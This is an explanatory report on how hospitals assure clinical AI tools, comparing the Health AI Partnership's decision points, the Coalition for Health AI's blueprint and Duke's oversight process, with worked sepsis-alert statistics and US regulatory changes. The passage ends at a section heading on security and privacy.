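# Three frameworks for assuring clinical AI: the Health AI Partnership decision points, the Coalition for Health AI blueprint and Duke's ABCDS Oversight

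## Why hospitals need their own checks on clinical AI

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, nurse or pharmacist information or advice about a particular patient in time to inform a decision. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as a warning that appears when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a known allergy to it. These simple forms follow rules written by programmers, while newer tools rely on patterns in past data. Some newer tools are prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a condition or event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a return to hospital within a month. Others are generative tools, which write text, such as a draft of the note a doctor files after a visit.

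No single authority in the United States tests all of these tools before hospitals use them. Health systems, the organisations that run hospitals and clinics and choose their tools, often have to find out for themselves whether a tool is safe, useful and fair for their own patients. Between 2021 and 2023, Duke Health, the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) each set out a way to do this.

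### From a score to an alert

A model that predicts sepsis, for example, takes a patient's latest temperature, pulse, blood results and age from the electronic health record at regular intervals and computes a score, say from 0 to 100. The score has no effect until someone at the health system picks a threshold, decides who gets an alert when a patient crosses it, and tells that person what to do next. If the threshold is 60 and a patient scores 64, a nurse gets an alert, examines the patient and calls a doctor, who may order blood cultures and start antibiotics. The patient benefits only if those steps happen sooner or more reliably than they would have without the alert, so even an accurate model can be worthless if its alerts go to the wrong person.

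Three numbers describe how accurate the alerts are. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. If it does not flag 855 of the other 950, its specificity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Here 40 alerts are correct and 95 are false, so the positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

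Unlike the other two, positive predictive value depends directly on how common the condition is (its prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used at a second hospital, where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, nurses there get 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of 7.5%. About one alert in 13 is correct, compared with nearly one in three at the first hospital. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, because hospitals treat different patients and record their care differently.

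This is the argument for local validation, which means testing a tool on the health system's own patients and data. The second hospital could run the model over last year's records, count the false alerts, and then change the threshold or decline to buy the model. A silent trial goes further by running the tool on live data without showing clinicians its output. For example, a project team could log every sepsis alert that would have fired over two months and compare the log with the patients who fell ill. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) also includes a period in a test environment, with real-world data, before live use.

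Passing those tests once is not enough, because a tool's performance can drift, or change over time, as patients, data or care change. A sepsis model might start to alert too often after the laboratory switches to a blood test that gives slightly higher readings. Clinicians may also rely too heavily on a tool's output, which is called automation bias. For example, a doctor who would have treated a feverish patient might hold off because no alert appeared. A silent trial cannot detect automation bias, because clinicians do not see the tool's alerts during it.

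### Regulation, assurance and governance

People use "oversight" for three activities that different parties carry out. Regulation is a state's decision to permit or forbid a product. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that a tool meets stated standards, so that others can rely on it. Either a hospital's own staff or an outside body can do this. Governance consists of the people, rules and powers by which a health system approves, monitors and stops its AI tools. The health system remains responsible for the result, whatever a regulator or tester has concluded.

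Hospital pharmacy has a regulator, a standards body and an accreditor. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) describes their roles when a pharmacist mixes a medicine for one patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, inspects only some of the pharmacies that do this. The US Pharmacopeia, a separate body, writes standards for the mixing and trains pharmacists in them. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, certifies pharmacies that follow the standards. The hospital is still responsible for the medicine the patient receives.

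Kim and colleagues found that clinical AI had no established equivalent of the pharmacy arrangements in 2023, and they gave two reasons why the market would not fill the gap unaided. Buyers cannot see how a vendor developed an algorithm or how it performs over time and in other places, and few health systems outside the largest research and teaching hospitals employ people who could find out. The researchers belong to HAIP, which exists to supply such guidance, so they had an interest in finding a need for it. However, a later review, *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Lin, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), also reported that regulators and health systems were still working out which processes are best. That review is not fully independent, because several of its authors are at Duke.

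Kim and colleagues also offer antibiotics as a warning. By their account, nearly 75 years passed after Alexander Fleming identified the harms of antibiotic resistance before structures were created to govern the drugs' use, and resistance caused 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019. The comparison is loose because resistant bacteria spread from one hospital to the next and a bad sepsis model does not, although many hospitals may buy the same one. The point about timing still applies, since it is harder to impose rules on a practice once everybody has adopted it.

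### Why many tools bypass the FDA

The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale, and software can count as a device. Congress narrowed that category in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also sets out. In plain words:

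1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a monitoring instrument.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

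A program that looks for tumours on a scan fails the first criterion and remains a device. A program that suggests a drug dose, and shows the doctor the guideline and kidney test behind the suggestion, can meet all four. The sepsis model is a harder case because a nurse can check the patient's temperature but can hardly retrace how an algorithm weighed several dozen inputs, and sepsis leaves her little time to try. The danger is automation bias, which the statute's fourth criterion is meant to address.

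The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. Critics of the older version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the agency was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, interprets the new version as letting companies sell more products without prior FDA review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026) call unusual for changes of this size. They also point out that the text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation.

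In rough terms, a tool's maker currently needs no FDA review if the tool meets all four criteria. If it fails one, the FDA's policies for device software apply. The FDA states that these policies continue to cover device software intended for patients or their caregivers. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the law but does not include instructions for hospitals on how to test tools.

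Kim and colleagues note that some uses of medical AI may count as the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. Algorithms that decide which patients get priority for a specialist service may also fall outside its authority. Even when the FDA has cleared a tool, it has judged the tool only for its stated use, so the people who run a ward still need to check whether it works with their patients and staffing.

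### The federal label for predictive tools

A second set of federal rules used to give hospitals some of the evidence they need. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, which gives developers a reason to meet the requirements.

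An earlier ONC rule, HTI-1, added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) reproduces the definition, which covers technology that derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce an output that supports decisions. From January 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool with certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, which ONC calls source attributes and most people call a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about medicine and AI, lists what they covered: the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plan. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

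ONC has now withdrawn both requirements in its final rule, HTI-5, issued on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's audit office, gives 28 December 2026 as the date the change takes effect, and the old requirements stand until then. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* records that ONC first planned to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. In the end it dropped 14 and revised seven, but it went ahead with its proposal on model cards.

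Its reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason is probably true but largely irrelevant. Nonalgorithmic reports that most of those who commented on the change opposed it, and some explained that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and are responsible for their safety. The committee that approved a tool needs to know where its training data came from, even if a nurse on a night shift does not. On cost, Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports a saving of $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards alone cost. The third reason is weaker for the many tools inside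 health records that never go to the FDA, a gap that the Cures Act opened, because only the discrimination rule covers them.

After December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to write them into its purchase contract and ask for them again each time the vendor updates the model. Large health systems can presumably insist on this, but a small rural hospital with one record vendor and no data scientist is in a weaker position. Monitoring will also fall to the hospital, because no certification requirement will oblige the developer to manage a predictive tool's risks once it is in use.

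Records from a Medicare pilot suggest what a buyer can find by checking. Vendors in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. These are payment decisions, not bedside ones, and the gap does not prove that the software erred, since it may have passed unclear requests to a human. But a buyer needs a record of both figures to see the gap and investigate it.

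### A general framework and three specific ones

The best-known general guide to this kind of work is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The framework is voluntary, applies to any industry and sorts the work into four functions. Governing means setting policies, assigning roles and making named people accountable, and it runs through the other three. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, with numbers where possible. Managing means deciding which risks to act on and then acting, if necessary by switching the system off. For the sepsis model, mapping would include asking which wards will get alerts, and measuring would include finding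 the positive predictive value on those wards. NIST does not say what value is good enough or who in a hospital should decide. The three health care frameworks cover more of that detail.

The Health AI Partnership (HAIP), a group of health systems and partners led from Duke, began work in April 2022 and published its framework in 2023. For the framework, Kim and colleagues interviewed 89 people, most of them at partner organisations, and used their answers to identify eight points at which a health system must make a decision about an AI tool.

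CHAI, an association of health systems, technology firms and others, published its blueprint in 2023. The blueprint describes the properties that CHAI's members agreed a trustworthy tool should have, but no hospital is obliged to follow it.

Duke Health has run Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight since 2021. It is a working committee inside one health system, and a tool must pass its reviews before moving to the next phase.

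## The Health AI Partnership's eight decision points

HAIP built its framework by asking people who work in and around health systems how they choose, deploy and maintain AI tools. Leaders from Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the law firm DLA Piper started the partnership with a grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*.

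Kim and colleagues recruited 11 healthcare organisations and two partner sites, Berkeley and DLA Piper, for the interview study. Six of the 11 were large academic health systems, including Duke. Two more, Kaiser Permanente and the Mayo Clinic, operate in several parts of the country. The other three were a health plan for people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and two non-profit technology suppliers. The suppliers support community health centres and safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who cannot pay.

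### How the researchers found the points

In one of two parallel pieces of research, the team spent six weeks in July and August 2022 working with designers from the consultancy IDEO.org. They held seven video sessions, in groups of 15 to 30, with participants including health system leaders and outside experts on AI ethics. Participants discussed where an AI tool would make sense, who would decide to adopt it, and what part ethics and equity might play. The designers then drafted a mock guide organized around decision points, because that matched how leaders approach a new technology.

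From April 2022 to January 2023, the researchers interviewed 89 professionals for about an hour each. They spent at least ten minutes on each of four stages, from finding a problem to managing a tool in routine use. Seventy of the 89 worked at partner sites: 34 in technical jobs such as data science, 19 in operations, 12 in clinical care and five in regulatory compliance. The other 19 were outside experts, including ten on bias. The team chose people for their expertise, found others through them, and stopped when further interviews yielded no new themes.

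The researchers coded the transcripts in two rounds, attaching labels to passages. In the first round they labelled each general idea. In the second they grouped the most frequent and significant labels by similarity into themes. They then arranged the themes under decision points, the format from the design sessions.

| Stage | Decision point | Sub-themes |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 1. Identify and prioritise a problem | Finding problems; ranking them; what AI can contribute |
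| Procurement | 2. Identify what an AI product would require | Requirements and feasibility; quality assurance; build or buy; aligning the affected parties |
| Development and adaptation | 3. Develop measures of success | Performance of the model; success of the whole solution |
| Development and adaptation | 4. Design a new workflow | Operational changes; technical changes |
| Development and adaptation | 5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and equity before clinical use | Data quality; validation; reducing risks; integrate or abandon |
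| Clinical integration | 6. Roll out the product | Communication; education and training; trust |
| Lifecycle management | 7. Monitor and maintain the product and its surroundings | Technical, operational and outcome monitoring; how often to review; who is accountable |
| Lifecycle management | 8. Update or decommission the product | Updating; decommissioning |

The interviews therefore supplied the content of the decision points, while the idea of dividing the work into them came from the design sessions. Other researchers might have counted six points or ten. The boundaries vary even within HAIP. Kim and colleagues put checks on data quality under point 5. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025), a presentation by two members of HAIP's Duke team, puts them under point 2, but the numbering matters little as long as someone does the checks.

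### Choosing a problem

At the first decision point, a health system decides which problem to solve. In some organisations, nurses and doctors took daily frustrations to their leaders, while in others executives chose the problem, sometimes before staff on the wards had raised it. Interviewees thought executives who chose the problem needed frontline staff to explain the context. They also warned that the people who use a tool may not be those who benefit. For example, emergency nurses take on extra work when they answer sepsis alerts, but much of the benefit may go to the intensive care unit, which receives fewer very sick patients.

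Vendors often disrupt this order by offering a product before anyone has named a problem. A clinical leader with a connection to a company could bring in its product without central review. One technical employee said that colleagues sometimes discovered only later that a department's new tool had not gone through the usual risk and security assessments. Some organisations responded by setting up a committee with authority over the whole enterprise.

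Health systems ranked problems by criteria such as the severity of the condition, the number of patients affected and the feasibility of a solution. One interviewee used "harm, heat and heart", meaning evidence that the hospital does something badly, pressure to act on it, and patients' stories. Radiology and cardiology may have more staff and money for spotting opportunities, so their problems can take priority over those of paediatrics or women's health. Interviewees wanted leaders to allocate resources without widening these gaps. A central committee will not guarantee that, because two of the criteria interviewees listed, feasibility and the use of existing digital infrastructure, favour departments that already have the equipment.

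Duke's innovation institute combines the two routes. As Balu and Hasan describe it, leaders name four or five priorities, and frontline staff write proposals with support from the managers who control resources. Reviewers invite about 20 teams to pitch and select about ten projects.

The last question at this decision point is whether the problem needs AI. Interviewees described many cases where software with simple rules could do the job at lower cost and with reasoning that staff could follow.

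### Requirements, and whether to build or buy

The second decision point is about what a tool would need: money, time, usable data, computer systems, perhaps regulatory approval, and staff who understand both the software and clinical care. Departments often assessed these needs separately and duplicated one another's work, so interviewees recommended a central team.

Buyers also tried to check a product's quality before committing to it. They read the published research and looked for evidence that the tool worked on patients like theirs, and equally well across subgroups. Many could not get the documents they needed, because vendors did not have them or would not share them. Kim and colleagues add that vendors have an interest in presenting their products as exempt from regulatory approval. Hospitals then have to check the products themselves, and they repeat the same work on the same product.

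Organisations built their own tools when they found nothing suitable on the market or distrusted what was available. Building let them see exactly how the model worked. They bought when a sound product already existed, or when they lacked the data and experts to make one. Buying freed staff to concentrate on introducing the tool into care, where interviewees thought they had the most to learn. However, adapting a bought tool could cost more than building one. Organisations worried about legal liability whether they built or bought. A small clinic without data scientists can only buy a tool or go without one.

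A decision also needs agreement among clinical, technical and operational leaders. Interviewees found it hard to work out who should have a say and to reconcile the priorities of those involved.

### Measures of success and the design of work

At the third decision point, the health system chooses two sets of measures. One describes the model and includes sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. The other describes the whole solution and includes patients' health, staff workload and cost. For the sepsis model, the second set might include how soon patients receive antibiotics and how many die.

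An expert on bias favoured measuring the false negative rate, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool misses, at the threshold the hospital intends to use. The expert said this rate shows "who needs something, and who isn't getting it". An interviewee from operations said that a hospital with very few resources should at least compare the tool's outputs across groups of patients, or ask the vendor to do so.

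Clinicians often defined success by the effects on patients, while managers wanted fewer readmissions or lower use of resources. It helps to agree on a definition before launch. If sepsis alerts bring treatment forward by an hour but don't shorten hospital stays, the clinicians may want to keep the tool and the finance department may want to cancel it. Balu and Hasan give a longer list of measures that also covers the software's speed, ease of use and security.

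The fourth decision point is the design of the workflow, meaning who does what and when once the tool is in place. Developers seldom know a ward's routine well, so interviewees wanted the eventual users to help design the workflow. One research group had written an autocomplete feature for the notes that emergency staff make when patients arrive. Its suggestions were accurate, but it was less popular than the researcher expected because it did not fit the way clinicians worked. A clinician gave the example of a model that needs a measure of cognitive decline which nurses record only sometimes. An alert could remind nurses to enter it every shift, which would improve the model but interrupt their work. One technical employee recommended displaying the tool's output as a single number or colour in a small part of the health record.

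HAIP's advice on how much to change workflows is inconsistent. Interviewees proposed keeping the new workflow close to the old one, while Balu and Hasan tell health systems not to rely on existing workflows and to adapt roles and the organisation to the problem. Both can be right, because staff will resist extra clicks, but somebody's job has to change if patients are to get antibiotics earlier. The decision points do not include a rule for how much disruption a given benefit justifies.

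At the fifth decision point, the health system tests whether the tool is safe, effective and fair where clinicians will use it, then decides whether to go ahead.

### Rollout, training and trust

The sixth decision point covers the launch. Staff need to know when the tool will arrive, who will use it, how it works, and where to get help or report a problem. Announcements were more effective when they came from clinicians or leaders whom staff trusted. One technical employee described a launch with plenty of communication, but monitoring later showed that people were not using the tool.

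Most training consisted of online courses and webinars. An expert on bias suggested that clinicians instead practise on about ten prepared cases using the real interface, but conceded that organisations short of money might not be able to arrange this. Interviewees were unsure whether to teach the basics of AI first, since many frontline staff had heard of it but knew little about it.

Getting staff to trust a tool appropriately was harder than training them. They must trust it enough to act on it, but not so much that they stop checking it. One organisation built a report showing the five factors that contributed most to a patient's risk score, and an interviewee said this had helped. Duke's innovation institute uses a "Model Facts" label to tell clinicians a model's purpose, performance and limits, and when not to use it.

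A regulatory expert doubted that a hospital could strike this balance. Doctors become inattentive when a tool is nearly always right and ignore it when it is often wrong. A tool that erred just often enough to keep them alert would probably waste their time. If the expert is right, better training will not solve the problem, and a hospital cannot rely on its clinicians' vigilance as its main safeguard.

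At the seventh decision point, the health system monitors the tool, how staff use it and the results for patients, and decides who is accountable for this work. At the eighth, it updates the tool or retires it.

### From common practice to good practice

HAIP uses interviews about what health systems do to offer guidance on what they should do, and the interviews support that step only in part. Kim and colleagues set out to study both the current and the "aspirational" state of AI adoption, and their results mix the two. For example, starting from a problem instead of a product emerged as a best practice, but interviewees also described vendors and well-connected clinicians getting round it. Involving members of underserved communities from the start was an aspiration. Many interviewees had never updated or retired a model, so much of point 8 describes what they hoped to do. In such cases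 the recommendation depends on the judgement of experienced people, which is a reasonable place to start but weaker evidence than a record of what worked.

Even where health systems actually used the practices, the interviews could not show whether tools chosen this way made patients healthier. When a team stops hearing new themes in interviews, it has probably covered the range of views in its sample. To measure the effect on patients, the researchers would have needed other evidence, and they did not compare health systems that followed the practices with others that did not.

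The sample also leaned towards large health systems, which made up eight of the 11 organisations, and towards technical staff, who made up almost half of the 70 partner-site interviewees. Only 12 of the 70 had mainly clinical roles, although four of the technical and operational staff also held clinical posts. The team interviewed professionals but no patients, even though its own design sessions had found that patients and communities were absent from decisions about AI. It recruited the 19 outside experts to fill such gaps, and three of them specialised in community engagement. Even so, much of the advice assumes that an organisation has data scientists, several committees and enough time to work with them.

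The researchers still had good reasons to start with existing practice. Health systems had no shared standard in 2023, and leaders in the design sessions wanted one that suited how they make decisions. Without knowing this, the researchers might have written guidance that was impossible to follow. Health systems were also reluctant to tell others how they govern AI because they were unsure about the rules, so they had little chance to learn from each other. The researchers also argue that the public can hold powerful organisations to account only if it knows how they make decisions.

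Their comparison with antibiotics supports starting early. Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Two medical societies published the first coordinated guidelines for hospitals in 1997, and California became the first state to require hospitals to review their antibiotic use in 2008. The Joint Commission made formal programmes a condition of accreditation in 2017, and the federal government made them a condition of Medicare and Medicaid payment in 2019. Professionals wrote guidance long before lawmakers acted, which is roughly what HAIP is trying to do for AI. But the federal rule came 22 years after the first guidelines, and that delay is a warning for HAIP.

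HAIP's *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) returns to the comparison, pointing to networks that bring antibiotic expertise to small hospitals and to medical societies that run national registries to work out best practice where none is yet clear. Kim and colleagues' interview study collected what staff said about their work, and it lacks the records of patient outcomes that a surgical registry provides. The eight points are a sound list of decisions that a hospital should not skip, but the study cannot establish the best choice at each of them.

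### What HAIP has built on the points

In May 2023 HAIP turned the points into free online guides. Hasan and Sendak count 31 of them in *Organizational Governance of AI*. Each guide explains why an issue matters and then how to deal with it step by step, according to Smith in *Health care AI is here*. Under point 1, for example, separate guides cover how to find problems across an organisation, rank them and judge whether a technical approach suits them. HAIP planned to update the material with new interviews and workshops, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health AI Partnership Publishes Best-Practice Guides* (2023). Later in 2023 HAIP mapped the guides to NIST's framework and other national documents, and released HEAAL, a procedure for assessing a tool's effect on health inequities.

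Guides do not help a clinic that has nobody to carry them out. Balu and Hasan write "Guidelines ≠ Readiness" in their presentation and add that national best practices often assume technical skills that small clinics lack. In 2024 HAIP therefore opened the Practice Network, a free 12-month programme for four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site picked a tool and received a project plan organised around the eight decision points, a mentor, and regular access to technical and legal experts. Two centres chose AI scribes, generative tools that listen to a visit and draft the note. The others chose a sepsis model, a model that predicts missed appointments and a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease.

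North Country Healthcare, a group of 13 small clinics in northern Arizona, chose a scribe. Its clinics had internet trouble almost daily, as Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports, and the supplier of its health record system was ending support for the version it used. Its chief information officer and compliance director both left after the work with HAIP began. When staff began writing rules for AI, they found their rules for ordinary data inadequate and had to fix those too. The eight points start too late for a clinic in this position, which needs a working network and a compliance officer before it can make much use of them.

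San Ysidro Health, in San Diego County, had a better experience, but only on its second attempt. One of its vice-presidents said of the first, "We were not ready. It wasn't the vendor, it was us" (Stewart, 2025, *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI*). The organisation then worked on its culture, persuaded its chief executive and set up governance for data and AI. Its project addresses a clear need, since only 47% of its patients with diabetes were getting the eye screening. This fits the main lesson a member of the Duke team drew from the network, which was to begin with a clear reason for wanting the tool (Center for Care Innovations, *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net*).

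HAIP now wants public money to extend this help across the country. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regional networks in which experienced organisations support weaker ones. They cite as a precedent a federal programme that helped small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of such a system, compared with 58% of the rest, although those that signed up may already have been keener to adopt one. They argue that governments should build this capacity before enforcing complex rules, because a strict duty to test every tool locally would shut poorer providers out of AI. Clinics do need skilled staff to run tests, but a clinic that cannot test a tool may be better off without it for now, because patients bear the risk if it goes ahead. An independent evaluation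 of the Practice Network was under way when they wrote but had no findings yet.

HAIP's most recent major product addresses the problem of vendors who withhold documents. In April 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* reported that the partnership had published a free list of what buyers should request and vendors should disclose. The list covers five areas: the tool's capabilities and intended use, its performance and regulatory status, the vendor's handling of data, the cost and work of integration, and the vendor's duties after installation. Unlike a model card, it includes costs, data retention and support. It is voluntary, however, so vendors can still refuse to answer.

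The partnership is still run from Duke, and by mid-2025 its network had grown to more than 22 organisations. In 2023, Mark Sendak, a co-leader of HAIP, told Smith that the partnership was not giving priority to working with vendors. Sendak, who helped to develop the disclosure framework, is now chief executive of Vega Health, which wants to run a marketplace for health AI tools. He has long experience of the problem, but now also has a commercial interest in how hospitals choose what to buy.

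## The Coalition for Health AI's elements of trustworthy AI

Whereas HAIP built its framework around the decisions a health system makes, CHAI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) describes the properties a tool should have before anyone relies on it. The 24-page document groups these properties under seven elements.

### How CHAI wrote the blueprint

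CHAI formed in spring 2022 and spent about a year on its blueprint. Its members held online workshops on four topics: bias, equity and fairness; testability, usability and safety; transparency; and reliability and monitoring. The first workshop lasted two days and led to a 15-page paper for public comment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *With Focus on Equity, Coalition for Health AI Readies Framework Release*. Papers on the other topics followed. CHAI posted a full draft of the blueprint in October 2022 and released the final version on 4 April 2023. By then, according to CHAI (2023), the coalition had more than 150 member organisations.

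A much smaller group steered the work, including leaders from Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, Johns Hopkins, Vanderbilt, Stanford Medicine's data science team and four parts of the University of California. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the federal government, also took part, as did Google, Microsoft, the analytics firm SAS and the health services company Optum. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which also funded HAIP, paid for the meetings. Six federal bodies, including the FDA and ONC, were observers, but the blueprint is not federal policy. The steering list includes no patient group or small rural hospital, although CHAI says patient advisory groups should help write standards.

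CHAI wanted a shared text for two reasons. First, many published models were poor. CHAI cites a study of 415 models that used medical images to diagnose COVID-19 or predict patients' risk, none of which met its intended purpose. Second, more than a dozen checklists and reporting standards already existed, but few gave a health system a complete way to assess a tool.

CHAI modelled its elements on the seven characteristics in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the general framework described earlier. It kept six as separate elements and included the seventh, "valid and reliable", in a broader element called "useful".

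### Useful and safe

CHAI considers a tool useful if it is valid, reliable, testable, usable and beneficial. Validity and benefit are easy to confuse, partly because CHAI mentions benefit in both definitions. A tool is valid if objective evidence confirms that it is accurate, operates properly and fulfils its intended purpose. It is beneficial if it improves the intended outcomes and overall health enough to outweigh its harms, including unintended ones.

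A health system could support a claim that the sepsis model is valid by testing it on the system's own past records. To show benefit, it would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts. If nurses already spot the same patients an hour earlier, the alerts add no benefit even if they are accurate. CHAI calls randomised trials the preferred standard for new treatments but thinks they do not always suit algorithms, so it recommends evaluation in stages. It does not specify how much evidence is enough.

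A reliable tool performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Evidence of reliability would be consistent results across wards and hospitals, and after changes such as a new laboratory instrument. CHAI also counts users as a source of unreliability, because clinicians may wrongly expect a new version of a model to behave like the old one.

Testability is the extent to which someone can verify that a tool meets all the other standards. An accurate product could still do badly on this if the vendor refused to let hospitals run it on their own records. Usability covers how effective, efficient and satisfying the tool is to use, normally as judged by its end users. A health system might time nurses as they respond to alerts and ask what gets in their way.

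NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. CHAI instead sets the baseline that a tool should not lead to worse outcomes than the status quo. This comparative standard fits medicine better, since nearly every treatment carries some risk, but it requires the hospital to know how its patients fared before it adopted the tool. CHAI concedes, in its discussion of benefit, that the status quo can be hard to define. It also warns against training a model on a proxy for the outcome that matters. For example, a sepsis model trained on antibiotic orders would learn to predict what doctors prescribe rather than who has sepsis.

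A Stanford team that belongs to CHAI found this element hard to apply. Nearly a year after the blueprint came out, *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) described the team's review of a model for hospital-acquired sepsis. Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting, and the team was unsure what "safety testing" would mean for it.

### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

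CHAI pairs transparency with accountability, which it assigns to the people who develop, deploy and maintain a tool. They must keep the tool open to audit, minimise harm, report any that occurs, and tell others about design compromises and ways to seek redress. A health system would have to name these people.

Transparency is the extent to which people can get information about a tool and its outputs. It covers the tool's users and those whose data it processes, including patients, even if they do not know that AI is involved. CHAI wants a record of how developers collected the data, whom they included and excluded, and what the data's limits are. It also wants information on the model's intended use, design decisions, performance and level of confidence in each output. Much of this overlaps with the 31 facts on ONC's model card.

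Explainability and interpretability are harder to tell apart, and many researchers use the words interchangeably. In the definitions CHAI takes from NIST, explainability concerns how a system works, while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. In NIST's shorthand, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

If a model gives a patient a sepsis score of 64, transparency lets the hospital find out that the model was trained on data from adult patients at three hospitals and that it sent an alert at 3 a.m. Explainability requires an account of how the model turns several dozen inputs into one score. Interpretability means that the doctor can tell what 64 means for this patient, perhaps a one-in-three chance of sepsis, mainly because of falling blood pressure. A vendor could make a complex model fully transparent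 by publishing every detail, without anyone being able to explain how it reached a particular score.

CHAI argues that doctors need both explainability and interpretability. They need to understand the tool's mechanism to judge how it will behave with the next patient, and the reason for the current patient's result to track down an error in it. CHAI does not propose a test for either property. A health system could devise one by giving clinicians past cases and asking them what each score means and when they would distrust it.

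### Fairness and the types of bias

This element's full name is "fair, with harmful bias managed". CHAI uses "bias" to mean unequal performance or outcomes for groups defined by protected attributes such as race. A health system would need to report subgroup performance and repeat its checks before and during training, and before and after deployment. CHAI does not set a fixed list of measures because the right ones depend on the setting.

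NIST sorts bias into three categories: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. CHAI adopts these and names several narrower types. In the table below, the examples of statistical and population bias are CHAI's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic bias | Data, institutions or society put a group at a disadvantage | A clinic offers a skin cancer tool only to light-skinned patients because it works poorly for others |
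| – Measurement bias | The quality of the data differs between groups | A finger sensor reads oxygen too high on darker skin, so a model rates those patients as healthier than they are |
| – Missing validation bias | Nobody tests the tool on a subgroup before deployment | A hospital never checks its sepsis model on pregnant women |
| – Label bias | Developers train the model on a biased stand-in | A model treats past spending as a measure of need, so patients who could not afford care look healthy |
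| – Modelling bias | The design of the model leads to unfair results | Developers tune a model for average accuracy, and it fails a small ethnic group |
| Computational and statistical bias | The sample does not represent the patients | Patients without electronic records are missing from the data |
| – Population bias | A group has too few data for anyone to judge performance | A training set contains very few American Samoan patients |
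| Human-cognitive bias | People misjudge what the output tells them | A nurse takes a low sepsis score as proof that a confused elderly patient is well |

A single case can involve several types of bias. Callahan and colleagues assessed a model meant to help cancer patients avoid unplanned emergency visits. Its developers had trained it on patients who came to the emergency department, so it might steer help towards people who readily seek care. The sample was unrepresentative, and visits are arguably also a biased measure of need. Adding patients who stayed at home would correct the sample, but correcting the measure would mean predicting something other than visits.

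CHAI's standard for fairness is less clear than its list of biases. CHAI compares this standard to a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one. Suppose sepsis alerts cut deaths by a fifth among white patients and make no difference among Black patients. Neither group is worse off, but the gap between them has grown. The tool seems to pass the noninferiority test but does little for CHAI's stated goal of equity, that everyone can achieve their full health potential.

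### Security, resilience and privacy

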